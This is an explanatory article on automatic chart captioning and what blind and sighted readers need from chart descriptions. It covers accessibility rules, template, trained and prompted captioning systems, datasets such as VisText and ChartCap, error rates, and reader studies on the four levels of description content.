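# Automatic chart captioning and what blind and sighted readers need from it

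## Chart descriptions and the people who read them

Automatic chart captioning is the use of software to describe a chart in text, including its type, the values it plots, how those values move and sometimes why. The text may accompany the chart or, for readers who can't see it, replace it. Researchers were building captioning programs in the 1990s. Vision-language models, which take images and text as input and produce text, can now write captions from a picture of the chart and a short instruction.

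Blind and low-vision readers depend most on chart descriptions. MIT News' *Making data visualizations more accessible* puts the number of people worldwide with visual disabilities at 253 million. Many of them use a screen reader, a program that speaks the text on a screen or sends it to a braille display, a device that forms braille with raised pins. A screen reader can't read a chart published as an image unless someone supplies a text description. Whether a model can supply a good one depends on what the blind or low-vision reader needs, which may differ from what a sighted reader of the same chart needs. Developers rank their systems by automatic scores, which may reflect what one group wants, what both want or what neither wants.

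### What a screen reader does with a chart

When a news page contains a line chart saved as an image file, the page's author can add alt text using the image's alt attribute in the page's code. If the attribute is missing, many screen readers read out the file name instead, as the accessibility guide a11ybot explains. The listener hears something like "chart final two dot P N G" and has to guess the rest from the surrounding text. If the attribute is present but empty, the screen reader silently skips the image. This is appropriate for decorative images, but if the image is a chart, a blind reader gets no sign that the page has one.

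A short label solves that problem but does little more. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, gives an example in *Understanding SC 1.1.1 Non-text Content (Level A)*, its guide to the rule on images. A bar chart of widget sales has the label "Figure one - Sales in June, July and August." From this, a listener learns that there is a chart and what it is about, but not which month had the highest sales.

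W3C's *Complex Images*, a tutorial for web authors, calls for two pieces of text for each graph or chart. The short description identifies the image and, where necessary, gives the location of the long one. The long description puts the essential information into words. For example, it would name the chart type and summarise the data and trends, with the figures in a table where practical.

Long descriptions are harder for listeners than for sighted readers, who can scan for the digits or skip to the last line. Listeners hear one word at a time. At 180 words a minute, a 150-word description takes fifty seconds, and the number they want may come in the final sentence. On ordinary web pages, screen reader users get round this by jumping from heading to heading, which WebAIM (2025), an organisation that audits web accessibility, describes as their main way of navigating. Alt text has no headings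 to jump between, and neither does text attached with aria-describedby, a common attribute that points to a description elsewhere on the page. W3C warns that screen readers treat that description as one continuous paragraph, so the listener hears the contents of a table without its rows and columns and cannot move around in it.

Vannini, Locher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated German Alt Text Generation for News Charts*, worked with charts from the Swiss newspaper *Neue Zürcher Zeitung*. They say that listeners cannot pause or skip a longer description during playback, so they argue for keeping the short and long texts separate. A listener can then hear the short text and decide whether to hear the long one.

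A better option for publishers is to put the long description on the page as ordinary content, with headings and a real table, and link it to the chart. If a captioning model returns a single block of prose, somebody still has to add that structure.

### Text beside the chart and text in place of it

When readers can see a chart's axes and line, the caption beside it can simply point out what matters in them. Carenini, Johnson and Salamatian (2024), in *Captioning Visualizations with Large Language Models (CVLLM)*, note that captions help readers grasp what a chart is for and can improve their understanding and recall of the data. If the caption is wrong, a sighted reader may notice the error by looking at the chart.

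Alt text has to give blind readers the information they would otherwise get from the picture. They cannot look at the picture to find what the alt text omits, and they may not notice its errors. The American Foundation for the Blind's *Beyond Alt Text* (2025) says of AI image descriptions in general that a blind user may take a wrong one at face value and act on it.

The two audiences overlap. A person with low vision may be able to follow the slope of a line but not read the small type on the axes. W3C advises authors to show long descriptions to everyone, because complicated images are also hard for people with learning disabilities and people who know little about the subject. Blind readers also hear the printed caption, since it is ordinary text on the page, so alt text that repeats it makes them listen to the same words twice. WebAIM counts this repetition as a defect.

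Much of the research uses "caption" for both kinds of text, which causes problems. Vannini and colleagues at first used descriptions from Statista, an online statistics portal, as reference texts (the model answers against which a machine's output is compared), but later dropped them. The descriptions included information that was not in the chart, and they often left out the chart type, the axis labels or the range of values. This does little harm when readers can see the chart, since they may welcome the background and can read the axes themselves. In alt text, the added information leaves readers unable to tell what the chart contains, and the omissions deprive them of the context they need to interpret the numbers. A system trained on such texts, or scored by its resemblance to them, will tend to write text that accompanies a visible chart, even if its developers say it is for alt text.

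### Four levels of content

Researchers commonly sort the content of a chart description into four levels, a scheme that Alan Lundgard and Arvind Satyanarayan of MIT developed while asking blind and sighted readers what they find useful. To illustrate the levels, we use an invented line chart of yearly visitors to a town museum, with 40,000 in 2020, 52,000 in 2021, 61,000 in 2022, 48,000 in 2023 and 74,000 in 2024. The right-hand column below follows the summary by Carenini and colleagues of what a writer or a program needs to produce each level. "Specification" there means the code or settings from which software draws the chart.

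| Level | A sentence about the museum chart | What it takes to write it |
|---|---|---|
| 1, construction | A line chart titled "Museum visitors, 2020 to 2024" has years on the horizontal axis and visitors, from 0 to 80,000, on the vertical axis. | The image or the specification |
| 2, statistics | Attendance was lowest in 2020, at 40,000, and highest in 2024, at 74,000, and it averaged 55,000 a year. | The data or the specification |
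| 3, trends | Attendance climbed over the period, apart from a sharp dip in 2023. | The chart as drawn, plus common knowledge |
| 4, interpretation | Attendance fell in 2023 because the museum closed its main hall for repairs, and the new hall brought the crowds back. | Knowledge from outside the chart |

The first two levels don't depend on who reads the chart. Anyone with the five values can confirm that they average 55,000. Level 3 involves judgement, because the 2023 figure is 13,000 below the year before, a fall of about a fifth, and two careful people could disagree over whether that is a "sharp dip" or a pause in a rising line. Level 4 cannot be checked against the chart, since the five points contain no information about a hall or repairs. The sentence might be true and well sourced, or a model might have generated it without any source.

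The difference between Levels 2 and 3 is sometimes small. "Attendance in 2023 was 13,000 lower than in 2022" is Level 2 because it compares two values, while "The rise broke once" is Level 3 because it describes the shape of the line, even though both sentences concern the same two points. The levels are not numbered by usefulness. MIT News reports that sighted readers in the study rated Level 4 highest, while blind readers rated it among the least useful.

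### What a vision-language model takes in

A vision-language model takes an image and a written instruction, such as to describe the chart for a blind reader in under a hundred words, and returns text. It converts both the image and the instruction into long lists of numbers, then uses these to generate the answer one word or piece of a word at a time. Developers usually leave some randomness in this process, so the same chart and instruction can produce different descriptions on different runs. Vannini and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash describe each of 27 charts ten times under identical conditions, which let them compare its descriptions with one another and with a human text.

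When the model has only the picture, it can read the museum's 2023 figure if "48,000" is printed beside the point. Otherwise, it must estimate the figure from the point's height against the axis. An estimate of 47,000 would do little harm, but one of 58,000 would nearly erase the dip, making both the Level 2 and Level 3 sentences wrong.

When the data table is supplied, the model can copy the figure 48,000 from it, but it still has to calculate the average and the differences. In the Swiss study, each request combined the chart image with an excerpt of the data in CSV form (a plain-text table), written instructions and a few sample descriptions. The image was still useful because some of the newspaper's charts had highlighted regions, forecast markers or notes on events, which a table of values may not record.

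A newsroom that writes alt text for its own charts has the data table, but a blind reader who runs someone else's chart through an AI app usually has only the image. Tests that supply the table therefore resemble the newsroom's situation much more closely than the reader's. The captions look alike in both cases, so a listener can't tell whether a number was copied from the table or estimated from the image.

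A model also may or may not receive the article surrounding a chart. The American Foundation for the Blind stresses that the content of a description depends on its audience and purpose, and a researcher needs a different description of a graph than a casual reader does. A model that receives only the museum chart cannot determine whether the article is about the town's finances or the closure of the hall.

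### What the rules require, and how often pages fall short

Success criterion 1.1.1 of W3C's Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) requires all non-text content to have a text alternative that serves an equivalent purpose, with exceptions such as pure decoration. The criterion is at Level A, the most basic of WCAG's three conformance levels, which are unrelated to the four levels of content. W3C says a short description is not enough for a chart, and accepts a short description together with a long one. An image fails the criterion if its alt text is just a file name, or if its description omits information that the image conveys through colour differences. On a chart, that information could include which line is which.

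The criterion does not set a length or mention the four levels. In W3C's widget example, the long description covers trends and "implications" comparable to those available from the chart. "Implications" could include a lot of Level 4 content or very little.

The European Accessibility Act, a 2019 EU directive, has applied since 28 June 2025, according to the Council of the EU's *Accessibility to products and services for people with a disability*. It covers consumer banking, e-commerce, e-books, and telephone and internet services, among others, and exempts service providers with fewer than ten employees and a turnover below €2 million. The text of the directive on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, gives non-binding examples of how to comply, including describing pictures on a website in text and accompanying a diagram with a text that identifies its main elements. The diagram example is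 less demanding than W3C's standard.

It is less clear how far the Act applies to journalism. Vannini and colleagues interpret it as binding on digital media providers and specifically mention charts. The European Commission's *Products and services covered* lists access to audiovisual media but not news sites. The Act more clearly covers a bank's chart of interest rates than a newspaper's chart of election results.

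Web pages often lack even basic alt text. Every year WebAIM runs an automated checker over the home pages of a million popular websites. Wissiak's *Unpacking the WebAIM Million report* quotes the 2026 finding that 53.1% of those pages had at least one image with missing alt text, down from 55.5% in WebAIM's own 2025 report. WebAIM also found that detectable accessibility errors of all kinds rose from 51 to 56.1 per page between the two reports.

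These percentages cover all images on home pages, so they don't show how many charts lack descriptions. The closest evidence on charts is anecdotal and some years old. MIT News reports that the MIT researchers looked for chart descriptions at FiveThirtyEight and the *New York Times* and found that most of the charts had none. WebAIM's count also excludes images with an empty alt attribute, so it misses charts wrongly marked as decorative. Wissiak reports that 10.8% of the images with alt text had something like "image", a file name or a repetition of nearby words. The checker can catch some worthless text like this, but it would not catch a fluent description that gives the wrong value for 2023.

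## How captioning systems are built

A captioning system has to get facts out of a chart and put them into sentences. The oldest method fills gaps in ready-made sentences with values from the chart's data. From about 2020, researchers trained large neural networks on thousands of charts paired with captions. More recently, they have given a general vision-language model a chart and a written instruction. Developers still use all three methods, and some of the better systems combine them.

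### Templates filled from chart data

A template system works from the chart's specification rather than its picture. Lundgard and Satyanarayan (2021), in *Accessible Visualization via Natural Language Descriptions*, give a Level 1 template that opens "This is a [chart-type] entitled [chart-title]" and then has slots for the name and range of each axis. For the museum chart, a program would read the stored settings and write that this is a line chart entitled "Museum visitors, 2020 to 2024", with visitors on the vertical axis from 0 to 80,000. Level 2 sentences also require the data, but little extra work. The program sorts the five values to find the highest and lowest, then divides their sum by five to get the average.

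Templates start to work less well at Level 3, because a programmer has to write a rule for every shape worth mentioning. *MatplotAlt* (Nylund, Mankoff and Potluri, 2025) presents a Python library whose rules compare each value with the next. It writes that the values "strictly increase" if every step is upward, and "generally increase" if there are exceptions. For the museum chart, it would produce something like "visitors generally increase up to their max in 2024". That is true, but the word "generally" is the only sign of the 2023 dip.

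A template system needs a person to write Level 4 content. *From Graphs to Words* (2024) describes a tool that retrieves a chart's data, title and notes from Datawrapper, an online chart-making service, and calculates facts from them. The tool then gives the user a text box to explain why the chart is there.

Numbers in template text are usually right because the program copies or calculates them. But the wording is typically stiff and repetitive, and the text omits anything the rules don't cover. Obeid and Hoque (2020), in *Chart-to-Text*, criticize early captioning programs for mostly telling people how to read a chart and not what it showed. Later programs selected facts but still put them into fixed sentences. An unusual chart type needs new rules, such as those McNutt, McCracken and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Accessible Text Descriptions for UpSet Plots* for a chart that shows how sets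 overlap.

### Models trained on pairs of charts and captions

A trained model learns from examples instead of rules. Developers collect charts and the text people wrote about them, then adjust the model until it produces similar text for similar charts. The model can then vary its wording and select what to mention, but it also learns any flaws in the examples.

Obeid and Hoque collected 8,305 bar and line charts from Statista, each with its data table and a human-written summary. Their model takes the data table as input, not the chart image. The table is split into records that each hold a cell's value, its column heading, its column number and the chart type. One part of the model predicts which records belong in the summary, and another writes the summary word by word.

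Obeid and Hoque adapted this design from a model for sports reports, which often wrote fluently about things that weren't in the data. Given a chart of how many Facebook fans each American football team had, it produced winning percentages memorised from its training text. They therefore replaced the data in the training summaries with placeholders. In "Broadcasting is the largest source of revenue", for example, the first word became a placeholder pointing to a heading in the table. In effect, the model learns to write templates, and the program fills in each placeholder from the table.

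This made the summaries more accurate. Crowd workers who checked summaries of 40 charts judged 51% of the new model's sentences factually correct, against 23% for the older model. But a pointer can still point to the wrong cell, and the words around the copied value can be nonsense. On the football chart, the new model gave the Dallas Cowboys' figure of 8.58 million correctly but described it as "an impressive win millions", and it put two teams in last place.

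Kantharaj, Leong and colleagues (2022) gathered 44,096 charts for a larger project, also called *Chart-to-Text*. The 34,811 charts from Statista came with data tables, but only 143 of the 9,285 from the Pew Research Center did. Because so many Pew charts lacked tables, they also tested captioning without them. They trained one version of the language model T5 on the tables and another on text extracted from the chart images with optical character recognition (OCR).

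Human judges compared captions for 150 Statista charts from two versions of a model, one given the chart's data table and the other given text extracted by OCR. They found the table version more factually correct on 55% of the charts and the OCR version on 12%, with ties on the rest. OCR picks up a number printed on a chart but not which bar it belongs to, so the model can attach a correct figure to the wrong name. OCR also can't recover values that aren't printed. The difference in accuracy was barely visible in BLEU, which counts word sequences shared with a reference text. The table version scored 37.0 and the OCR version 35.3.

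The training text also determined the mix of content in the captions. Kantharaj and colleagues sorted the sentences of 100 summaries from each source by level. Under 1% of Pew's sentences described the chart's construction (Level 1), while about 13% gave context from outside the chart. Pew's editors were writing for people who could see the chart, so their text contains almost no Level 1 examples for training a model.

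### VisText and the four levels

To correct this, Tang, Boggust and Satyanarayan (2023) built *VisText*, a dataset of 12,441 captioned charts designed around the four levels. They took the data from the Statista part of *Chart-to-Text* and redrew it as single-series bar, line and area charts in varied styles.

Every chart comes as an image, a data table and a scene graph. A scene graph is a text record of each bar, point, tick and label in the drawn chart, with its position. For the museum chart, the table would have five rows of years and visitors. The scene graph would also give the coordinates of the 2023 point, which is drawn below its neighbours. Tang says in MIT CSAIL's *Researchers teach an AI to write better chart captions* that a scene graph is "like the best of both worlds", because it holds almost everything in the image but is text, which language models handle well.

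Each caption has two parts. A program generated the Level 1 text from templates with randomly varied wording, because earlier research had found that crowd workers leave out structural details that blind readers need. Crowd workers wrote the Level 2 and 3 text. Each worker saw a chart with its Level 1 text and described the trends and patterns, under instructions not to repeat that text or draw on background knowledge. When the team checked 230 of these captions, about 40% of the statements were Level 2 and 56% were Level 3.

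Tang and colleagues left Level 4 to future work. They had noted that blind readers disagree about its usefulness, but they did not explicitly explain why they omitted it. *Chart-Supported or Model-Supplied?* (Eliza and Rahman, 2026) attributes the omission to Level 4's dependence on outside knowledge and subjective interpretation. This explanation fits the instruction to the crowd workers. Two workers who knew different things about the museum would explain the 2023 dip differently.

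To control the level of a caption, the team put a short prefix in front of the model's input. In each round of training, the model received every chart twice, once with a Level 1 prefix and the Level 1 text, and once with a shared prefix for Levels 2 and 3 and the crowd workers' text. A user can then choose either prefix or run both. Adding this control barely changed the scores. The control is fairly coarse, because the shared prefix means a reader can't ask for the numbers without the trends.

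The type of input mattered far more. On a BLEU scale from 0 to 1, models that received the data table or the scene graph scored 0.32, and a model that received only the image scored 0.07. Adding the image to the table or scene graph brought no clear gain. Tang and colleagues suspect the image-processing parts of the models were the problem, since they had been trained on photographs rather than charts. If so, the result reflects the image software of 2023 and shouldn't be used to judge today's models. The comparison may also have understated how well scene graphs work, because memory limits forced the team to cut inputs off at 1,024 characters. Scene graphs averaged 948 characters and tables 426, so many more scene graphs were cut short.

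The team then read 176 captions from the scene-graph model. About half of the Level 2 and 3 statements were accurate. The table below lists the recurring errors, with invented examples based on the museum chart.

| Error | What it would look like | Share of statements |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | "Attendance rose from 2020 to 2024. Attendance rose from 2020 to 2024." | 31.2% |
| Identity | "Attendance was lowest in 2021, at 40,000." | 22.9% |
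| Direction | "Attendance fell from 2020 to 2024." | 8.5% |
| Value | "Attendance peaked in 2024, at 64,000." | 3.2% |
| Stability | "Attendance rose steadily from 2020 to 2024." | 1.1% |

The team also found 20 statements that made no sense. The figure for value errors is low partly because the team counted a mistake as an identity error whenever it could have been either. In bar charts, the model often gave the right maximum but attached it to the next bar.

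Some of these errors do more harm than others. A listener will notice a repeated sentence and lose a few seconds, but will probably believe a caption that gets the direction of a trend wrong. Boggust told MIT CSAIL that an automatic score might penalise both errors equally.

### ChartCap and the problem of unsupported text

VisText avoided unsupported statements by asking crowd workers to describe only what the chart showed. That is slow and expensive for hundreds of thousands of charts, and VisText's own charts were all drawn by one piece of software. For *ChartCap*, Lim, Ahn and Kim (2025) wanted a large number of real charts, but most real charts have captions that depend on the surrounding document. One of their examples is a line chart from a paper on RNA structure. Its original caption lists the simulation's parameters and explains why some error bars are missing, neither of which anyone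 could learn from the chart. A model trained to write such sentences from the image alone has to make them up, which is usually called hallucination.

ChartCap has 565,000 real charts. It replaces every original caption with one that AI models wrote from the image, to deal with unsupported statements in the originals.

The filtering started with 3.1 million images from existing datasets. An open model, InternVL2.5-8B, removed diagrams, illustrations and images with several charts, which left 1.2 million. OpenAI's GPT-4o then identified each chart's type and title. Keeping only nine common chart types left 577,000 images.

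For each chart type, a schema lists what the caption must contain. A line chart's caption gives the title, axes, legend and labels, then some individual values, the highest and lowest points, the range, the trend and comparisons between values. A pie chart has no axes or trend, so its caption covers the categories, their values, the extremes and comparisons. Captions for scatter plots also cover clusters and anomalies. The team took the analytical items from a test of how well non-experts read charts. The schema therefore reflects how sighted people use charts, which may not be what a blind reader would ask for.

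The *ChartCap* team used GPT-4o to fill in the broad parts of the schema, such as trends, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to fill in details such as exact values. In a trial on 100 charts, reported in the paper's supplement, GPT-4o was right 96% of the time on the broad parts but only 68% of the time on details. Claude was right 93% of the time on the broad parts and 94% on details. The team instructed both models to answer "not specified" when an item was missing, and not to guess or include anything not visible in the image, except when estimating values and ranges. A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, turned the answers into prose.

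In the last step, people checked the captions. Comparing a long caption with its chart point by point took a person about 145 seconds, so the team had Claude convert each caption into code that redrew the chart. A person then compared the two charts, which took about six seconds. A caption with a mistake or too little detail should produce a chart that looks wrong. In a test on 100 captions, the method passed no incorrect ones and rejected a tenth of the correct ones.

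The team checked 68,000 captions this way and kept 56,000 as the test set. They did not do this for the 509,000 training captions, where the main assurance is a manual check of 100 samples in which the extraction step was 94% accurate. A quick visual comparison would catch a missing line or the wrong chart type, but if a caption misstated the museum's 2023 figure as 47,000, the redrawn point would look almost the same as the original. Lim and colleagues also turned redrawing into an automatic score, the Visual Consistency Score.

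The ChartCap team fine-tuned Phi-3.5-vision, a small open model from Microsoft, on ChartCap's captions. Crowd workers compared the model's captions with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's on 100 charts, and found the small model's more informative in 76% of comparisons and more accurate in 60%. On VisText charts, they also preferred its captions to the dataset's own by about 60 to 40. When the team trained the same model on 250,000 original captions, its similarity scores fell below those of the version without fine-tuning. That comparison favours ChartCap because the reference texts were in ChartCap's style, but such a large drop suggests that the original captions were poor training data.

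ChartCap's captions may not suit people who listen to them. They average 231 words, compared with 34 to 62 in the older collections of real charts, and take 77 seconds to hear at 180 words a minute. Listeners spend some of that time hearing that the chart has no legend or labels. The crowd workers judged how informative and accurate the captions were, but not what they would be like to listen to.

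### General models given a prompt

Users can caption charts with a general vision-language model, like the one in the Swiss newspaper study, without supplying a chart dataset. They can change what the model describes by rewriting the instruction rather than retraining it.

MatplotAlt's prompts are a typical example. Each contains two sample descriptions, a length limit and a list of what to include, which gets longer as the user selects higher levels. At Level 1 the list covers the chart type, title, axes and labels, and at Level 4 it also includes context that explains the data. The model may not follow these instructions. When Nylund and colleagues requested Level 3 descriptions, up to 5% of the results contained Level 4 material.

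Prompted models typically make mistakes that sound plausible. In one case, OpenAI's GPT4-turbo said that only one of two line plots had a clear spike, when both did. In several others, it wrongly gave 2008 or 2009 as the lowest point on a chart and cited the economic crisis, apparently relying on a familiar story rather than the plotted data. Nylund and colleagues call such errors "deceptive" if a reader couldn't detect them without seeing the chart.

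### Rules and a model on the same figure

MatplotAlt is especially useful as evidence because it offers both a rule-based and a model-based description of the same figure. It works with Matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library, in computational notebooks, which are documents that mix code, text and charts. An earlier survey of 100,000 notebooks found that 99.81% of the images generated by code had no alt text.

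Descriptions of Matplotlib figures can come from rules or from a vision-language model. An author can add a description by changing one line of code, and a blind reader can run a command that describes every Matplotlib figure in someone else's notebook. The rule-based method takes the values and settings directly from the chart object in memory, so nobody has to supply a data table. The other method sends the chart image to the model, and the user can add the data table, the rule-based description or both to the prompt.

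To compare the routes, the team marked errors by hand in 100 descriptions of each kind. They used VisText charts redrawn in Matplotlib, and then harder figures from Matplotlib's example gallery. They also marked captions from a model that the VisText team had trained. A researcher who uses a screen reader full time helped review the error categories. A description counted as correct only if it had no errors, and leaving out something a reader would need counted as an error.

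| System | Input | Correct out of 100, VisText charts | Correct out of 100, gallery figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| MatplotAlt's rules | The chart object | 48 | 10 |
| VisText's trained model | Image and data table | 3 | not tested |
| GPT4-turbo | Image | 10 | 33 |
| GPT4-turbo | Image and data table | 33 | not tested |
| GPT4-turbo | Image and rule-written text | 45 | 39 |
| GPT4-turbo | Image, table and rule-written text | 50 | not tested |

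On the simple VisText charts, the rules were much more accurate than the model on its own. Adding the table more than tripled the number of correct descriptions the model wrote, and adding the rule-written text helped even more. But the best combination scored only two points above the rules alone, so the model added almost no accuracy, though it may make the prose more natural.

The model also repeated the rules' mistakes. MatplotAlt had no rule for area charts, so its text gave the wrong chart type for 30 of the 100 charts. GPT4-turbo could have corrected this from the image, but it still got the chart type wrong 28 times when its prompt included the rule-written text. Without the chart-type errors on area charts, the two combinations that used rule-written text would have reached 61 and 65.

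The order reversed on the gallery figures. The rules produced only 10 correct descriptions out of 100, mainly because 67 lacked necessary context. Factual errors were less common, and 65 of the 100 descriptions had none.

Anscombe's quartet shows what the rules miss. It is a well-known set of four small datasets that have almost identical averages and trend lines but look completely different when plotted. For the fourth dataset, the rules correctly gave an average of about 7.5 and the slope of the trend line. With the data table in its prompt, GPT4-turbo generated a caption describing nearly all the points at the same horizontal position, with one far off to the side. This pattern is what the figure is meant to show, but the library had no rule for detecting it.

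VisText's trained model did worst, with three correct captions, though 59 of its captions had no factual errors. It avoided errors mostly because its captions contained very little information, and only five mentioned any specific values.

GPT4-turbo is now several generations old, and its result of 10 out of 100 is out of date. Its successors read images far better, so the advantage of supplying data has probably shrunk.

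### Whether the system receives the data

Supplying tables, captions and similar material along with the chart image still helps some newer models. Eliza and Rahman tested three and found that this extra material improved the numerical accuracy of GPT-5.4 and Llama 4 Scout by a few percentage points but made no clear difference for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

Whoever needs the caption often can't get the chart's data, as the Pew charts showed, so one option is to recover it. Kantharaj and colleagues used software to rebuild data tables from chart images and got about 77% of the data right. Captions written from the rebuilt tables picked out relevant facts slightly less well than captions written from the originals. If a web page draws its chart as vector graphics, which store shapes rather than pixels, a program can extract the scene graph directly, though this doesn't work for a screenshot.

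A data table doesn't record how the chart is drawn, so a system that must describe both the numbers and their presentation needs the table and either the chart's image or its specification.

All of these are easiest to get while someone is making the chart. Tang and colleagues propose building captioning models into charting software, which already holds the table, the image and the scene graph. The software could link each claim in a draft caption to the rows or marks behind it, and the chart's author could correct mistakes before publishing. Boggust likewise suggests offering these systems as tools for authors instead of captioning "everything in sight with AI". The museum chart's author would also know whether the main hall really closed in 2023.

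## What readers say a description should contain

*ChartCap* took its list of required contents from a test of how well sighted people read charts. Other researchers have asked readers directly, by having them rank descriptions, interviewing them, or showing them a captioned chart and having them write down what they remembered. Much of this work builds on Lundgard and Satyanarayan's 2021 study, *Accessible Visualization via Natural Language Descriptions*, which developed the four levels of content and tested them with 30 blind and 90 sighted readers.

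### Where the four levels came from

Lundgard and Satyanarayan wanted to base their categories on descriptions people had written. News sites had hardly any, so they started with 330 descriptions by students in a graduate class on data visualization and added their own for 20 of the same charts. They sorted the sentences into rough groups, such as how the chart is built, what trends it has and what background it leaves out. Then they wrote more descriptions and tried to place every sentence in a group. When a sentence didn't fit, they changed a group or added a new one.

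They then tested these groups on a larger set of descriptions. They chose 50 charts (bar charts, line charts and scatter plots) and paid 120 people on Prolific, a site that recruits participants for online studies, to describe five each, which produced 582 descriptions containing 2,147 sentences. Both researchers independently labelled every sentence and settled disagreements by discussion. The four levels are the categories they ended up with.

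The labels depend on what a sentence tells the reader, whatever its style. "Income is positively correlated with age" and "for the most part, income goes up with age" are both Level 2, because they report the same computable fact.

Level 3 made up 42.9% of the sentences, Level 2 35.1%, Level 4 12.9% and Level 1 9.1%. These shares don't show what people write without guidance, because the Prolific writers received ready-made Level 1 sentences and instructions to go beyond them. They got this help because students who had little guidance in the earlier round tended to write short descriptions with little information, and sometimes just repeated the title and axis labels. The Prolific writers also didn't know that blind people might read their descriptions. The levels therefore classify what sighted people write about charts, and blind readers took part only in the next stage.

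### How the two groups ranked the levels

For the ranking study, Lundgard and Satyanarayan picked 15 charts and assembled four descriptions of each from sentences in their collection, with one level per description. One chart plotted women's life expectancy against men's for rich and poor countries. Its Level 2 text gave average lifespans, its Level 3 text mentioned a visible gap between the two groups, and its Level 4 text attributed the gap to things like healthcare and food.

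Readers imagined coming across each chart in a setting such as an academic paper, then ranked its four texts from least to most useful. The researchers deliberately didn't define "useful". They also included a fifth text unrelated to the chart, which let them discard answers from people who weren't reading. Each blind reader ranked the texts for all 15 charts and each sighted reader for five, giving 450 sets of rankings from each group.

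| Level | Blind readers | Sighted readers |
|---|---|---|
| 1, construction | Mostly least useful, but most useful in 101 of 450 rankings | Mostly least useful, but most useful in 87 of 450 rankings |
| 2, statistics | Among the most useful | Often second from the bottom |
| 3, trends | Among the most useful | Often second from the top |
| 4, interpretation | Among the least useful | Often at the top |

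The chart's type, topic and difficulty made no significant difference to these results. But some of the gaps between levels are less certain than they look in the table. In Lundgard and Satyanarayan's pairwise tests, sighted readers' preference for Level 4 over Level 3 fell just short of statistical significance. Blind readers' rankings didn't clearly separate Level 2 from Level 3. They also ranked Level 4, which explains the chart, about as low as Level 1, which lists its axes.

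Level 1 was the only level that split readers. Many ranked it at the bottom, a smaller group ranked it at the top, and few placed it in between. The blind readers' comments help explain this. One called descriptions that only covered axes and colours "almost useless", while another thought the same content would make "a great description" if combined with Level 2 or 3. Twelve of the 30 blind readers said the best descriptions would combine levels. The ranking task couldn't show this preference because each description contained only one level. Level 1's low average rank is therefore a poor reason to leave out the chart type and axes.

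Some blind readers preferred Level 3 to Level 2 because it gave the overall shape of the data in ordinary words. One wanted to know "how a layperson sees it, not a statistician".

Nineteen of the 30 blind readers (63%) were emphatic that a description should leave out Level 4 content, the writer's interpretation and background. One asked for "straight facts, not presumptions or guesstimates". Lundgard told MIT News that he hadn't expected the objection to be so closely tied to "agency and control as a disabled person". By contrast, 37 of the 90 sighted readers (41%) said the most useful descriptions told a story, drew a conclusion or offered deeper insight. Only four sighted readers said that a description should exclude such content. MIT News reported that "most" sighted readers preferred a story, which overstates the 41% who said so in their comments.

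However, some of the disagreement between the groups may come from a difference in what they were given. According to the study's supplement, *corpus summary and evaluation*, sighted readers could see the chart while they ranked the texts, and blind readers had only a sentence about where they had supposedly found it. For blind readers, a text with only Level 4 content explains a pattern that has not been described to them. Sighted readers can already see the pattern and have little use for a sentence about the axes. A better test would give blind readers a full description at Levels 1 to 3 and then ask whether they wanted an explanation added.

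The explanations were also fairly weak. The paid online workers who wrote them had no particular expertise in life expectancy or share prices, so "guesstimates" was a fair description. Readers who rejected these explanations might accept one from a named expert.

The groups also differed in recruitment and education. The researchers found the blind readers through friends and Twitter, and the sighted readers through Prolific. A bachelor's degree was the highest qualification for 60% of the blind readers and 40% of the sighted readers. On average, the blind readers rated their understanding of statistics at 5.9 out of 7. People this comfortable with numbers may be keener than most to work out a chart's meaning themselves.

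### Order, length and the data table

In *Communicating Visualizations without Visuals*, Jung, Mehta and colleagues (2022) studied how to put a description together, which ranking single-level texts can't show. They interviewed 22 people who use screen readers every day, 21 of them blind and one with low vision. Over Zoom, each participant read four shortened news stories, each with a chart whose alt text was in a different style. One was brief, one gave details such as axes and colours, one described the trends and one supplied the data values. After each chart, the interviewers gave a full description and asked how the participant would improve the original alt text.

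Half of the participants said the chart type was helpful, especially at the start. Many had learned the common charts at school, often from raised or embossed versions, so the words "bar chart" gave them a frame that the later details could fill. They wanted a summary next, then the details, then the data. Alt text for the museum chart in that order might read:

"This line chart shows yearly visitors to a town museum from 2020 to 2024. The visitor axis runs from 0 to 80,000. Attendance rose from 40,000 to 74,000 over the period, but fell by 13,000 in 2023. The figures are in the table below."

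Participants noticed when a description left out the axes, and the axis range helped them picture the chart's limits. Nobody minded when the spacing of the tick marks was left out. Fourteen of the 22 participants stressed trends, and participants wanted trends described with figures and dates. Four also asked about spikes, dips or outliers, which in the museum chart would be the fall in 2023.

Readers disagreed about whether a description should mention colour. Some liked knowing the colours because they were trying to picture the chart as a sighted person would see it, and one traced its shape with a hand while listening. Others found colour distracting, particularly on a shaded map where the percentages were already available. Colour also caused trouble when a description relied on it later. One listener heard that orange meant English and blue meant maths, then had to go back and check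 when the text mentioned the colours again. Jung and colleagues recommend naming the subject in such cases, as in "the English cluster".

Most participants suggested two to eight sentences. One thought more than six was too many, and a few didn't mind the length if the information was there. Several published guidelines that the team had collected advised one or two sentences but gave no evidence. Research on images in general also points towards longer descriptions. *Grounded Intuition of GPT-Vision's Abilities with Scientific Images* (2023) cites a 2022 study by Kreiss and colleagues in which blind and low-vision participants preferred longer descriptions and sighted participants showed no clear pattern. But descriptions can still be too long. ChartCap's captions average 231 words, which would fit into eight sentences only if each had about 29 words.

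Participants also wanted plain and neutral wording. Some didn't know what a "gradient" was and suggested "shade". One objected to using the word "only" to describe a change, because it sounded like an opinion. Another thought someone other than the article's author should write the alt text.

All 22 participants wanted access to the data, both for practical reasons, such as looking up their own state on a national map, and to check what the article told them. One had read that a figure was rising gradually, then found from the table that it flattened out in places. Participants with an HTML table navigated it easily, while those who heard the same values in the alt text had to keep remembering which column they were in. Participants also liked tables with a stated sort order and wanted to know how the numbers were calculated.

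These preferences for a table came from a comparison with numbers strung together in alt text, which is easy to improve on. In *A Spatial Knowledge Acquisition Comparison Between Digital Visual Thematic Maps* (2026), blind participants compared a table with an interactive text map, which let them explore a map non-visually. They rated the text map 4.10 on average and the table 1.95, and performed better with the text map. Tables are especially limited for maps because rows of regions don't show which ones are neighbours. But *GeoVisA11y* (2026), a paper on a question-answering system for maps, also criticizes data tables in general for making broader patterns difficult to pick out. A table works best as a supplement to a sentence about the trend, which is roughly how Jung's participants wanted to use it.

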